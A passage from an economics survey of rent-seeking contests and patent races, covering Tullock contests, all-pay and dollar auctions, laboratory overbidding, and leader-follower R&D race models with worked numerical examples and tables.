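where k measures how decisive a given lead is. A firm that spends nothing keeps some chance of winning, which Hirshleifer thought realistic where the loser has places of refuge or the winner tires. The cross-partial of expected profit is now

Πxy = V·k²·p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

It is positive when p is above one half, which again means the firm outspends its rival. The pattern of leader and laggard still holds, but the best response is quite different. If each unit of effort costs the same, a firm that competes at all spends a fixed amount more than its rival, matching each increase dollar for dollar until, at some point, it drops to spending nothing.

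In Hirshleifer's example, k is 0.04 and the prize is worth 400 to one firm and 100 to the other. The first firm wants to outspend its rival by 65.8, so it would spend 165.8 against 100 and 265.8 against 200, but it would spend nothing once the rival's budget passed about 307. The second firm does best to spend nothing, whatever its rival spends. In equilibrium the first firm spends 65.8 and the second spends nothing but still has a 6.7 percent chance of winning. If both firms valued the prize at 100, neither would spend anything. This could not happen under Tullock's rule, because a firm that spent one cent against a rival's zero would win the whole prize. If both valued it at 400, each would want to outspend the other by 65.8, and no pair of fixed budgets would satisfy both.

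The hump returns if further effort becomes more and more expensive. Kirkegaard shows this for a large family of contests, including Tullock's rule and the usual difference rules, in which spending improves the odds of a good performance and the best performance wins. In all of them, a rival's extra spending raises the return on the favourite's own spending and lowers the return on the underdog's, provided that luck affects both in the same way. If one firm pursues a riskier line of research than the other, the underdog's spending may no longer raise the favourite's return.

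Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, argue that the usual pattern is built into the standard formulas and need not hold in every industry. They propose a rule with the cross-partial

2a(x − y)

for the probability of winning. When a is positive, the signs are the same as in Tullock's contest. When a is negative, they reverse, and more spending by the leader makes the laggard's next dollar *more* effective. Sorokin and Matros suggest that strong patents produce the first case, because the leader's research closes off the field, and that easy imitation produces the second, because the leader's discoveries reach the laggard. They offer this as an interpretation and do not test it on data. Even in the reversed case only one of the two firms sees complements, and at equal spending the cross-partial is still zero. It has to be, in any smooth contest that treats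 the firms alike, because the two cross-partials must be equal by symmetry and must also cancel out.

### When the higher bid always wins

In a more general version of Tullock's rule, the firm's chance is xʳ/(xʳ + yʳ), and luck matters less as r rises. Two equal firms each spend r·V/4 as long as r is no more than 2, so at r = 2 their combined spending equals the entire prize. The shape of the hump also depends on r. According to *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024), a player's best response changes smoothly while r is at most 1, but above 1 it jumps to zero once the total effort is high enough.

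As r grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the higher bid always wins and both bidders pay what they bid. With a prize of 100, the best response to a known bid of 40 is a cent more, and the same is true of a bid of 99. The best response to a bid of 100 is zero. Two firms that kept responding to each other would raise their bids to 100, where one would drop out. The other would then cut its bid to a cent, and the bids would start rising again.

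No pair of fixed bids is stable, so in equilibrium each firm randomises its bid. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the rival is equally likely to bid any amount from 0 to 100. A bid of b in that range wins with probability b/100, so it returns b on average and costs b. Since every such bid earns zero on average, the firm is willing to randomise in the same way. The average bid is then 50, and the two bids add up to 100 on average, the full value of the prize. Economists call this full dissipation. It holds only on average, and half the time the two firms together spend more than the prize is worth.

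Firms waste much less when the prize is worth more to one than to the other. If it is worth 100 to one firm and 50 to the other, the weaker firm will never bid above 50. In equilibrium, it stays out half the time and otherwise bids anywhere from 0 to 50, while the stronger firm always bids in that range. The weaker firm's expected bid is 12.5 and the stronger firm's is 25, for a total of 37.5, compared with 100 if the prize were worth 100 to both. The stronger firm keeps an expected profit of 50.

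### The dollar auction

Shubik (1971), in *The Dollar Auction game*, described a different route to heavy spending. An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder in open bidding, but the second-highest bidder must also pay their bid. Shubik, who played the game at parties, wrote that once there are two bids "the paradox of escalation is real". Conversable Economist's blog post *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) gives the arithmetic for a player who has bid 95 cents when a rival bids a dollar. He loses 95 cents if he stops, but only 5 cents if he bids $1.05 and wins. The rival then faces the same choice, and the bids pass the value of the prize with no obvious place to stop.

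In a sealed all-pay auction, nobody would bid $1.05 for a dollar. A player in Shubik's game does so because he has already lost the 95 cents he bid earlier, and another 10 cents might win him the dollar. A newcomer would have to pay the full $1.05, so he would stay out. The escalation therefore depends on money already sunk, whereas strategic complementarity can arise even when each player chooses only once.

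Ødegaard and Zheng (2017) prove in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* that the auctioneer cannot expect to collect more than the dollar in equilibrium, contrary to Shubik's conjecture. In some equilibria, two bidders escalate until they have used up everything they could have gained. In better ones, three bidders stay in the game, the lowest bidder repeatedly outbids the other two, and all three keep some of the surplus. The limit holds for bidders who foresee the whole game, so when real bidders together pay more than a dollar on average, they have misjudged something or want more than the money.

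### Overspending in the laboratory

People in experiments usually spend far more than the equilibrium amount in Tullock's contest. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed 30 studies with equal players and found significant overspending in 28. The median excess was 72 percent, and the excess in those 28 studies ranged from 10 to 256 percent. In several of them, participants lost money on average. The excess is smaller in simple settings. Using a regression across the studies, Sheremeta predicts an excess of about 22 percent when two players start with as much money as the prize is worth and face new opponents each round.

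The excess grows with the number of players, as shown in an experiment by Lim, Matros and Turocy that Sheremeta reviews. The prize was 1,000.

| Players | Predicted spending each | Actual spending each | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 325 | 650 |
| 4 | 187.5 | 302 | 1,208 |
| 9 | 98.8 | 326 | 2,934 |

Players spent about the same amount however many rivals they had, although under the theory they should have spent less as the number of rivals grew. As a result, nine players together spent almost three times the value of the prize.

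Sheremeta rejects the explanation that people overspend because they fear what their rivals will spend. The reason follows from the hump-shaped best response. With two equal players, the equilibrium is at the top of the hump, so a player who expects his rival to spend either more or less than the equilibrium should spend less himself. Mistaken beliefs in either direction would therefore produce underspending. The argument is exact only for two players. With four players and a prize of 100, someone who wrongly believed that his three rivals were spending only 25 in total would raise his own budget from 18.75 to 25. But no belief justifies spending more than a quarter of the prize, and in the Lim experiment the average player spent more than that in every group. People also overspend when they can see their rival's choice before making their own.

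Simple mistakes explain part of the excess. Sheremeta gave groups of four a prize of 120, for which the equilibrium is 22.5 each. Players who could spend up to 60 spent 29.3 on average, and those who could spend up to 40 spent 21.0, close to the averages of 30 and 20 that random choices would have produced. Sheremeta concedes that people with more money may also care less about losing it. Players lose little by making mistakes in these games. In the two-firm example with a prize of 100, a firm that doubles its spending to 50 still expects to earn 16.7 instead of 25.

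Many people also like to win. When Sheremeta offered a prize of zero, more than 40 percent of participants still paid to compete for it, and those who paid more also tended to pay more for the real prize. In another experiment he reviews, two-thirds of the players behaved as if they cared about earning more than the others. Overconfidence is another possible explanation. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) finds that it raises spending when it is mild relative to the number of players and lowers spending when it is strong.

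Some of this would matter less to a firm than to a student spending the experimenter's money. Pairs who decided together spent 25 percent less than individuals, players who had earned their stake spent less than those who were given it, and contestants who could talk to each other often colluded and spent almost nothing. Chowdhury and Marini (2023), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reanalysed the same 30 studies and found that the excess was about 45 percentage points higher in games played once than in games repeated against changing opponents. They warn that the data, which come from five Western countries, did not let them weight the studies by precision.

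All-pay auctions also produce overspending, at least with more than two players. With two, Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, report that it does not always appear. They also note that bids cluster near the top and bottom of the range instead of spreading evenly, so people seem either to bid high or to drop out. Lugovskyy, Puzzello and Tucker (2010), in *An experimental investigation of overdissipation in the all pay auction*, found that repetition reduced overspending but did not by itself eliminate it.

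The theory predicts the direction of changes in spending better than the level of spending. In a later survey, Sheremeta (2018) concludes that most of these directional predictions hold in the laboratory, including the prediction that unequal players spend less than equal ones. In the example with prizes of 100 and 50, inequality cuts both firms' budgets by 11 percent. But Chowdhury and colleagues report that in the laboratory, inequality discourages weaker contestants more than stronger ones.

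## Patent races between equal firms

Tullock's rule describes who wins a prize but not when they win it. In a patent race, the first firm to make a discovery wins the prize, so a firm's spending affects both its chance of winning and how soon the discovery comes. Economists developed the standard models of these races around 1980. Two of them differ only in when firms pay for their research, but equal firms' budgets are substitutes in one and complements in the other.

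### Discovery at random

Suppose several firms are looking for the same invention, and the first to find it gets a patent worth V on the day of discovery. No firm knows how long its search will take. A firm that spends x has a hazard rate of h(x), its chance per unit of time of making the discovery if it has not already done so. More spending raises the hazard rate, though usually by less with each extra dollar. At a hazard rate of 0.2 a year, a firm searching alone would need five years on average.

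Let a be the sum of the rivals' hazard rates. The expected wait for the first discovery is then 1/(a + h), and the firm wins with probability h/(a + h), which is Tullock's rule with hazard rates in place of dollars. A patent that comes later is worth less today. If firms discount the future at a rate of r a year, the expected value of the prize at the start of the race is

V·h/(a + h + r)

The discount rate has the same effect in this formula as one more rival's hazard rate. Since a rises when a rival spends more, the cross-partial derivative has the same sign as the effect of a higher a on the firm's marginal return.

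### Paying in advance

In the model that Loury (1979) set out in *Market Structure and Innovation*, each firm pays x once, at the start, and its hazard rate is fixed from then on. Its expected profit is

Π = V·h/(a + h + r) − x

If h′ is the extra hazard rate that one more dollar buys, the marginal return is

Πx = V·h′·(a + r)/(a + h + r)² − 1

and when a rises, the marginal return changes by

V·h′·(h − a − r)/(a + h + r)³

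The effect of rivals' spending on the marginal return to a firm's own spending has the same sign as h − a − r, where h is the firm's hazard rate, a is its rivals' combined hazard rate, and r is the discount rate. With two equal firms, h = a, so the expression equals −r. With more equal firms, a is larger than h, so the expression is still negative. The budgets of equal firms are therefore always strategic substitutes.

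The result is close to the one for Tullock's contest, and *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) points out that the two games are strategically equivalent if the firms are patient. When r is zero, the slope of each equal firm's best response is again zero. Discounting makes it slightly negative.

Loury also showed that each firm spends less when more firms join the race. Under a mild stability condition, though, their combined hazard rate rises, so the discovery comes sooner on average.

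### Paying until someone wins

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed the way firms pay. A firm now spends x per year until someone makes the discovery, and then it stops. (It may also pay a fixed cost to enter, which does not affect its choice of x.) The expected bill, discounted to the start, is x/(a + h + r), so a faster rival shrinks the bill as well as the expected prize. Expected profit becomes

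Π = (V·h − x)/(a + h + r)

Setting the marginal return to zero and rearranging gives

h′·(V − Π) = 1

Here Π is the firm's expected payoff from staying in the race. It is constant throughout the race because a firm that has searched for three years without success is no closer to the discovery than one that has just begun. Spending another dollar a year raises the firm's yearly chance of discovery by h′, and discovery replaces Π with V. The firm therefore increases its spending until h′(V − Π) equals one dollar.

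A rival that speeds up lowers Π but leaves V alone. The gap between winning now and racing on widens, and the firm has reason to spend more. At the best response the marginal return changes with a by

(V·h′ − 1)/(a + h + r)²

which is positive whenever the race is worth running, because V·h′ − 1 equals Π·h′.

Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, explains the disagreement between the two models by what a firm can save if it loses. In Loury's model, a firm pays its full cost up front, so a faster rival lowers its expected reward but not its cost, and the firm invests less. In Lee and Wilde's model, a firm stops paying once it loses, so a faster rival lowers both its expected reward and its expected cost.

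Suppose, for example, that the patent is worth $230 million, the discount rate is 5 percent a year, and a firm spending x million dollars has a hazard rate of √(x/500), so that $20 million buys a rate of 0.2. In Loury's model the firm pays the x million once, while in Lee and Wilde's it pays that amount every year.

| Rival's hazard rate | Best single payment (Loury), $ million | Best yearly spending (Lee and Wilde), $ million |
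|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8 | 6.0 |
| 0.1 | 27.4 | 11.6 |
| 0.2 | 28.7 | 14.7 |
| 0.4 | 25.6 | 18.0 |
| 0.8 | 16.8 | 21.1 |

The values in the middle column rise and then fall, as in Tullock's contest. Two equal firms settle at 28.5 each, just past the peak, where an extra dollar from one leads the other to cut its budget by about 4 cents. The values in the right-hand column rise from top to bottom, and two equal firms there settle at 13.8 a year each.

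If a third equal firm joins, each firm's single payment falls from 28.5 to 24.6 in Loury's race, while its yearly spending rises from 13.8 to 17.7 in Lee and Wilde's. The expected wait for a discovery falls in both races, from 2.1 years to 1.5 in Loury's and from 3.0 years to 1.8 in Lee and Wilde's. Evidence that more competitors bring earlier discoveries is therefore not enough alone to show whether the firms' budgets are complements or substitutes.

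Reinganum thought it more reasonable to assume that firms pay for research until someone wins, since a firm beaten to a perfect patent can and would stop its own research. This assumption describes researchers' salaries well but poorly describes the cost of a laboratory built for a single project, which the firm has paid whether or not it wins. Most research budgets include both kinds of cost, so whether a rival's spending raises or lowers the return on a firm's own depends on how much of the money the firm could still save after losing.

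### The profit incentive and the competitive threat

*Strategic R&D Policy* (Beath, Katsoulacos and Ulph, 1989) extends Lee and Wilde's race to firms that already sell something. A firm in the model has two motives for spending on research, which correspond to the two ends of its best-response curve. The profit incentive is how much it would spend if its rival spent nothing, and the competitive threat is how much it would spend if its rival spent enough to be almost certain of succeeding at once. If the threat is larger than the incentive, the curve slopes upwards.

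The profit incentive and the competitive threat depend on different comparisons. Ulph and Winters (1994), in *Strategic Manpower Policy and International Trade*, explain that a firm with no active rival compares the profits it would make with the new technology to those it makes today, while a firm whose rival is about to discover the technology compares them to what it would earn after the rival had it. Suppose a firm earns 10 million a year now, would earn 18 million if it won the race, and would earn 4 million if it lost. The profit incentive is then 8 million a year and the competitive threat is 14 million. Without imitation, the threat is usually larger because losing is normally worse than the firm's current position.

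A firm without a rival also has less reason to hurry, because a delay postpones the invention without the risk of losing it to someone else. In the table above, the firm earns nothing today and nothing if it loses, so winning gains it the full value of the patent compared with either position. Even so, it spends 6 million a year against an idle rival and would spend close to 26 million against an extremely fast one.

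Spillovers weaken the competitive threat, because a firm that can use its rival's findings has less to fear from the rival's research. In Ulph and Winters's version, a share β of each firm's research benefits the other, which multiplies the comparison behind the threat by 1 − β, so it is close to zero when β is near 1. The profit incentive can remain, especially for a firm that earns little today. The firm's best response then slopes downwards, meaning that it does less research when its rival does more and relies on the rival's findings instead.

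Ulph and Winters used the two motives to examine a government subsidy to one country's firm. Many trade economists had favoured such subsidies because they lead the foreign rival to cut its spending in a market where each firm can pursue its own line of research. In a race without spillovers, the foreign firm spends more instead, and the subsidy leaves the subsidising country worse off. Ulph and Winters add that answering such questions requires knowing whether a firm gains or loses from its rival's spending, as well as the slope of the firms' responses.

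### What the loser receives

Reinganum's model allows losing firms to earn something by imitating the winner. Each of n firms chooses how fast to acquire knowledge, at a cost that rises with the square of the speed. The first to succeed receives one payoff, and the others immediately receive a smaller one at no further cost. No firm will discover anything after a fixed final date. A larger payoff for the winner raises every firm's effort, and a larger payoff for imitators lowers it at every moment before the final date.

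With perfect patents, additional rivals make each firm work harder, as Lee and Wilde had found, but with imitation they may not. In one of Reinganum's examples, all n firms end up selling the same product, whether they won or lost the race, and each earns 4/(n + 1)² of what a patent holder would have earned, or 44 percent with two firms and 25 percent with three. Each firm's effort falls as the number of firms grows. Firms still do some research, even though imitating pays as well as inventing, because none can be sure that another will succeed in time.

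Doraszelski (2008), in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, removed the final date and found an exact condition for the sign. Two equal firms choose efforts u and w. Effort is the hazard rate itself, and it costs u²/2 per year (this is the simplest of the cost functions Doraszelski allows). The winner gets V and the loser gets L. The value of being in the race, Π, satisfies

r·Π = u·(V − Π) + w·(L − Π) − u²/2

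The left side is the yearly return that the firm could earn by selling its place in the race for Π and investing the money. The right side is what the race yields in a year: the chance of winning times the gain from winning, plus the chance of losing times the change that losing brings, minus the cost of the effort. The best effort is

u = V − Π

The rival's effort w does not appear in this equation, so it can affect the firm's choice only by changing Π. Differentiating the value equation gives both effects:

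dΠ/dw = (L − Π)/(r + u + w)

du/dw = (Π − L)/(r + u + w)

The firms' efforts are strategic complements exactly when losing the race (L) is worth less than continuing it (Π), and substitutes when losing is worth more. Doraszelski calls the first case a preemption game and the second a waiting game.

He works out one example of each, with V = 0.23 and r = 0.05. If the amounts are in billions of dollars, the winner-take-all example is the race in the right-hand column of the table above. The last row of the table below comes from applying his slope formula to his results.

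| | Winner takes all (L = 0) | Free imitation (L = 0.23) |
|---|---|---|
| Effort of each competing firm | 0.1667 | 0.0726 |
| Effort of each that maximises joint profit | 0.0853 | 0.1290 |
| Joint profit when they compete | 0.1282 | 0.3163 |
| Highest possible joint profit | 0.1455 | 0.3326 |
| Slope of the best response | 0.17 | −0.37 |

When the winner takes all, each firm works almost twice as hard as would be best for the two together. They can expect a discovery in three years instead of nearly six, and their joint profit is 12 percent lower than it could be. With free imitation each does little more than half of what would be best for both, and the expected wait is about seven years instead of four. (The joint optimum counts only the firms' profits and leaves out what the public gains from the invention.)

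The slope of 0.17 is Π (half of 0.1282, or 0.0641) divided by r + 2u (0.3833). Recomputing the equilibrium with a prize of exactly 0.23 gives a slightly different effort, 0.166, apparently because the published prize was rounded from about 0.2308. The slope is 0.17 either way. For equal firms this is also the slope in dollars, so a firm spends 17 cents more when its rival spends a dollar more.

That response is weak for a race with so much excess effort. If both firms started at the joint optimum of 0.085 and one could count on the other to stay there, it would still raise its own effort to 0.149. Only the remaining rise, from 0.149 to 0.167, is a reaction to the rival's doing the same. Nearly four-fifths of the excess therefore arises because each firm ignores the harm it does to the other, and would exist even if neither responded to the other's effort.

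A firm's best response slopes upwards throughout when the loser's payoff is below about 0.12, a little over half the winner's, and downwards throughout when it is above. This threshold equals what a firm with no rival could expect to earn from the research. At the threshold, a firm loses nothing when its rival wins, so it chooses the same effort, 0.11, whatever its rival does. Beath and co-authors' two motives give the same threshold, since the profit incentive here is V minus the value of racing alone and the competitive threat is V − L.

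Doraszelski also shows that the right pair of payoffs can remove the excess effort. If the two payoffs must add up to 0.23, a winner's payoff of 0.158 and a loser's of 0.073 lead each competing firm to choose an effort of 0.0853, the joint optimum from the winner-take-all case. The loser's payoff then equals the value of racing, and neither firm's effort affects the other's profit or best choice.

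### Why harm and complementarity coincide here

The two derivatives above are the same expression with opposite signs, so in this model a rival's effort raises the firm's marginal return exactly when it lowers the firm's profit. Doraszelski proves that the firms do too much research in exactly the same cases. From this model alone, one might conclude that harm from a rival makes a firm spend more.

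Anything that lowers the firm's value of staying in the race, Π, also makes winning at once more attractive, because the gain from winning is u = V − Π. The payoffs V and L are fixed, so a rival can affect the firm only through Π. If any part of this arrangement changes, the two effects no longer occur together. In Loury's race, a rival's spending always lowers the firm's profit, but equal firms respond by spending less.

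The rival's research can also do damage outside the race, like the fixed damage d in the worked example. If the rival's laboratory also improves other products and takes a fixed amount of the firm's sales, no matter who wins or when, V and Π fall together and the firm's best effort doesn't change. If imitation were easy enough, the firm would even reduce its effort in response to a rival that was harming it on balance.

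The rival's effort might also reduce the prize, for example because a well-funded rival would bring out a substitute soon after losing. If both V and Π fall but V falls by more, the firm has less to gain from winning and cuts its effort.

### What random discovery leaves out

All these models are memoryless, meaning that the time a firm has already spent searching without success does not affect its chance of success from then on. This property makes the models solvable, but Reinganum warned that her result, in which firms' strategies depend on the date but not on the knowledge they have built up, would not carry over to other patterns of discovery. It also means that neither firm can ever be ahead. In *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, Doraszelski (2003) let past research contribute to the chance of success, and a firm's response to its rival's knowledge then depended on how much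 knowledge it had itself.

The models also add the firms' hazard rates together, which makes two laboratories always twice as likely as one to make the discovery. *Returns to Scale and Strategic Regimes in Innovation Races* (Müller and Upmann, 2026) drops this assumption in a model of when firms choose to invest. If the firms' research efforts largely duplicate each other, a second firm has little reason to enter, and each tries to invest first. If the efforts are productive enough together, investing early brings no advantage and the firms invest at the same time.

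Firms in the standard models also learn nothing about the prize as they search. In *The Last Shall Be First*, Arnold, Möller and Roux (2025) study a race for an innovation of uncertain value, in which leaders and laggards revise their expectations in opposite directions, so the firm that gains an early advantage is sometimes not the most likely to win.

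## Races with a leader and a follower

If past research counts, unlike in a memoryless race, one firm can be ahead of the other. Each firm can then react both to its rival's spending and to its rival's progress. A firm may have reason to spend more when its rival's budget rises, but to spend less when its rival makes progress.

### How a small lead can end a race

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) asked how large a lead must be before the follower gives up. In their first model, one firm starts slightly earlier than the other. Each firm either does research at a fixed cost per year or leaves the race for good, and its hazard rate of discovery rises with its experience. A firm alone would expect a profit, but if two firms both continued until the discovery, each would expect a loss.

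The follower leaves at once, however short the leader's head start. Both firms lose money early on, when a discovery is unlikely, and hope to earn it back later. If both stayed, the leader would eventually have enough experience to break even by continuing to the end, even against an active rival. The follower would still expect a loss at that point, and it would leave because the leader was certain to stay. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower has no reason to spend anything in the meantime.

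Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, after the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small amount. The follower gives up even if its chance of making the discovery first would have been almost as good as the leader's. A small lead can't drive the follower out if the prize is large enough for both firms to profit from racing to the end.

It also fails if the follower can leapfrog, meaning move ahead of the leader before the race ends. This can happen by luck in a race with several stages. A less experienced firm may complete a preliminary invention first, and its rival may then leave. Depending on the costs and the prize, the follower in such a race leaves at the start, stays until a fixed date, or stays unless the leader completes the first stage too early.

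A follower can also catch up unseen. In another of the paper's models, firms need a fixed number of steps to reach the discovery. In each period a firm can rest, take one step or take two, and two steps in one period cost more than twice as much as one. Firms learn their rivals' moves only after each period. Suppose the prize is worth 100, one step costs 4 and two steps cost 12.

If the firms are level with four steps left, both take two steps at a time. Each spends 24 for an even chance of the prize, whereas a firm alone would spend 16 and move more slowly. If one firm is two or more steps behind, it gives up, and the leader slows to one step per period.

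When the gap is one step, the leader and the follower both randomise, because no pair of fixed choices is stable. If the leader takes one step, the follower wants to take two and draw level, but if the leader takes two, the follower wants to stop. The leader wants to take two steps if the follower does and one if the follower stops. As in a contest for a fixed prize, the leader wants to raise its effort when the follower does, while the follower wants to cut its effort when the leader raises its own. With three steps left for the leader and four for the follower, the leader takes two steps 68 percent of the time and the follower stops 91 percent of the time.

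The longer it takes to observe a rival, the larger the gap a follower can hope to close. Fudenberg and colleagues show that halving the delay halves the largest gap at which the follower still competes. As the delay approaches zero, only firms that are exactly level compete.

In Harris and Vickers's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Competition affects its behaviour only in the first stage, if at all, so most of the spending in such a race is not a response to a rival.

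### Races in several stages

*Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) divides Lee and Wilde's race, in which firms pay for research until someone wins, into two equally difficult stages and lets firms vary their effort freely. The leader always spends more than the follower. If the follower completes the first stage and draws level, both firms raise their spending, and competition is then at its most intense. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, also found that the leader spends more than the follower in a model where only the gap between the firms matters and, under certain conditions, in one that tracks each firm's progress separately.

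Vickers (1985), *Patent Races and Market Structure*, contains an earlier version of the second model that can be solved by hand. Suppose the winner receives $1 billion, a hazard rate of x costs x²/2 billion dollars a year, and firms do not discount the future. The rates below are each firm's chance per year of completing its current stage.

| Stages left for the leader and the follower | Leader's rate | Follower's rate |
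|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 (level) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 2 and 2 (level) | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 1 and 1 (level) | 0.67 | 0.67 |

When the leader has one stage left and the follower has two, the leader spends about $70 million a year. If the follower completes a stage and catches up, the leader's yearly spending roughly triples to about $220 million, and the follower's rises sevenfold.

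A firm's incentive to spend depends on what it would gain from its next success. When the leader has one stage left and the follower has two, the leader's position is worth about $620 million and the follower's about $80 million. The leader would gain $380 million by finishing. The follower would gain only $250 million, because its next success would just bring it level, in a position worth $333 million. Once they are level, each would gain $667 million by finishing. The former leader has more to gain than before because its position is now worth less, and the former follower because its next success would now win the prize.

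A leader with one stage left wins about 80 percent of the time when the follower has two stages left, and about 94 percent when the follower has three. At the larger gap both firms slow down, so the race comes close to a monopoly, although the follower never fully drops out. In a variant that Vickers calls a tug-of-war, the prize goes to the first firm to get a given number of stages ahead. The leader's effort is twice the follower's when it is one stage ahead, four times at two stages, and eight times at three.

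### Reacting to a budget and reacting to progress

In Grossman and Shapiro's model, the follower retreats even though its budget is a strategic complement to its rival's, not a substitute. They point out that each firm's best response slopes upwards at every position, because a success by the rival always lowers the firm's expected profit. This is Doraszelski's condition for equal firms, with the loser's payoff replaced by the value of the firm's position after the rival's success.

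The same condition gives the size of the responses in Vickers's race. When the leader has one stage left and the follower has two, the leader would spend 69 cents more if the follower spent an extra dollar, and the follower would spend 9 cents more if the leader did. Spending is a strategic complement for both firms, but much more strongly for the leader, which has an advantage to protect.

Suppose two firms each have two stages left, and one of them completes a stage. The leader's spending rises by a few million dollars a year, and the follower's falls by half, from about $64 million to $31 million. The follower cuts its spending entirely because its position is worse, since the leader's extra spending alone would have led it to add less than $1 million. An observer with data on the two budgets but not on progress would see one rise as the other fell and wrongly conclude that they were substitutes.

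Grossman and Shapiro found that the effect of a first success is ambiguous in theory. The leader has a reason to spend more because it is closer to the prize, but also a reason to spend less because its rival is weaker. In most of their simulations, the leader sped up and the follower slowed down. The follower was most likely to drop out if the prize was small or fixed costs were high. It never sped up in the simulations, although they constructed an example with only two possible speeds in which it does.

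Their result on drawing level also applies when a leader licenses its first-stage findings to the follower. The licence saves the follower from repeating the work, but it starts the most expensive phase of the race at once. The two firms gain jointly only if the saving is larger than the added spending.

### When knowledge lets the leader relax

Some followers work harder than the leader. After the company Celera Genomics challenged the public Human Genome Project in 1998, the project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003. Celera had started behind but had a draft of the genome by 2000. Doraszelski cites this case to motivate his 2003 model of a race in which firms accumulate knowledge.

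In the model, a firm's current research, u, adds to its stock of knowledge, z, and some of that stock may be lost over time. Both contribute to the hazard rate:

h = λ·u + γ·z^ψ

Here λ and γ measure how much current research and stored knowledge matter, and ψ determines whether each further unit of knowledge adds the same amount (ψ = 1), less (ψ below 1) or more (ψ above 1). If γ is zero, the race is memoryless. If research costs u²/2 a year, the firm's best effort is

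u = λ·(P − V) + V′

where P is the value of the patent, V is the value of the firm's place in the race, and V′ is how much one more unit of knowledge would add to V. The leader's place is worth more than the follower's, so it gains less by winning today. It can also cut its spending cheaply, because the knowledge it already has may produce the discovery anyway.

Doraszelski solved the model numerically for 1,458 combinations of parameters. When knowledge had constant returns, the follower spent more than the leader in every case he could solve reliably, and the gap in knowledge narrowed. Competition was most intense when the firms were unequal, the reverse of the result in races with stages. The follower still remained less likely to win. In one example, the follower started with no knowledge and the leader with one and a half times the level at which both firms' knowledge would eventually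 settle. The follower spent more throughout, but its chance of having won, if the race had ended by a given date, rose only from 14 percent to 28 percent.

The follower outspends the leader because stored knowledge adds to the hazard rate on its own. In a race with stages, a completed stage adds nothing to the hazard rate until the firm pays for the next one, and it makes the next success more valuable. Doraszelski suggests that his result would weaken if the hazard rate were the product of current research and knowledge, though he did not solve that version. An extra dollar would then buy more progress for the firm that knew more, and a leader that stopped spending would have no chance of success. Increasing returns to knowledge also weaken the result. When the contribution of knowledge rose with its square, the follower spent more at every stage of the race in only 13 percent of cases.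 In many of the others, it held back until it had built up enough knowledge.

How a firm reacts to its rival's knowledge is a separate question from which firm spends more. With constant returns, a firm cut its spending as its rival learned more when the patent was worth 0.00435, but raised it when the patent was worth a hundred times as much. An advanced rival may end the race soon, so the firm would have to sustain high spending only briefly, which makes a last burst of effort worthwhile if the prize is valuable enough.

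### Escaping competition

The races described so far end with one discovery. In many industries, firms improve their products repeatedly, and today's laggard can lead later. Aghion, Harris and colleagues (2000), in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*, model such an industry by assuming that a laggard must catch up with the best technology before it can compete for the lead.

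Suppose that a firm one step ahead earns 10 a year, a firm one step behind earns nothing, and level firms earn 4 each. Ignoring later innovations, a level firm gains 6 by pulling ahead and a laggard gains 4 by catching up. If competition becomes tougher, level firms cut their prices and earn, say, only 1 each. A level firm then gains 9 by pulling ahead, because innovation lets it escape the price competition between level firms. A laggard gains only 1 by catching up, because it then faces that competition.

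In Aghion and colleagues' 2000 model, the wish to escape competition almost always outweighs the discouragement, so tougher competition speeds up growth. A little imitation also nearly always raises growth, because it leaves firms level more often, but too much reduces it.

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, found that innovation first rises with competition and then falls, forming an inverted U. When competition is weak, firms with equal technology have little reason to pull ahead, so most industries stay level and a little more competition increases innovation. When competition is fierce, level firms soon separate and laggards have little reason to catch up, so most industries have a discouraged laggard and more competition reduces innovation. The model also predicts a wider average gap between leaders and followers as competition increases. Data on British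 firms' patents in the United States fitted the model's predictions well.

Neither the model nor the data measure how a firm responds to a rival's budget. Tougher competition changes what a firm earns in each position, while a larger rival budget changes how likely the firm is to end up in each. The two can pull in opposite directions. Suppose that two level firms each try once to innovate, that the rival succeeds with probability y, and that the firms stay level if both succeed or both fail. If level firms earn π, raising its own chance of success from 0 to 1 would gain a firm

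(1 − y)·(10 − π) + y·π

The return to innovation is 6 − 2y when π = 4 and 9 − 8y when π = 1. If the rival's chance y is 30 percent, tougher competition, which lowers π from 4 to 1, raises the return from 5.4 to 6.6. If a larger budget raises the rival's chance to 40 percent, the return falls to 5.2 when π = 4 and 5.8 when π = 1. The firms' budgets are therefore substitutes, and tougher competition makes them stronger substitutes, even though it leads both firms to do more research.

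The sign would change if the firms paid for research until one of them succeeded, for the reason Grossman and Shapiro give. Budgets could therefore be either complements or substitutes in an industry that does more research when its profit margins shrink.

### Patent races in the laboratory

Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, tested a version of the race in which firms see each other's moves with a delay. In eight sessions, 94 participants played 470 two-player races, each against a new random opponent. The first to reach 16 points of knowledge won 20 units of experimental money, worth 5 Canadian dollars. If both players reached 16 together with equal knowledge, they shared the prize. In each round a player could invest 0, 1 or 2 points, at a cost of 0, 0.2 or 0.8. If both invested, each received an extra point, because the experiment assumed that firms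 doing research also learn from each other's.

Each participant played five long races, in which the players began at or near zero, and five short ones, in which they began at or near 8. Players started level, two points apart or four points apart, and in the unequal races everyone had a turn as leader and as follower. Half of the sessions began with the long races. In theory, level players should always invest 2. If the gap is two or more, the leader should invest 1 and the follower nothing. (At a gap of one, both should randomise.)

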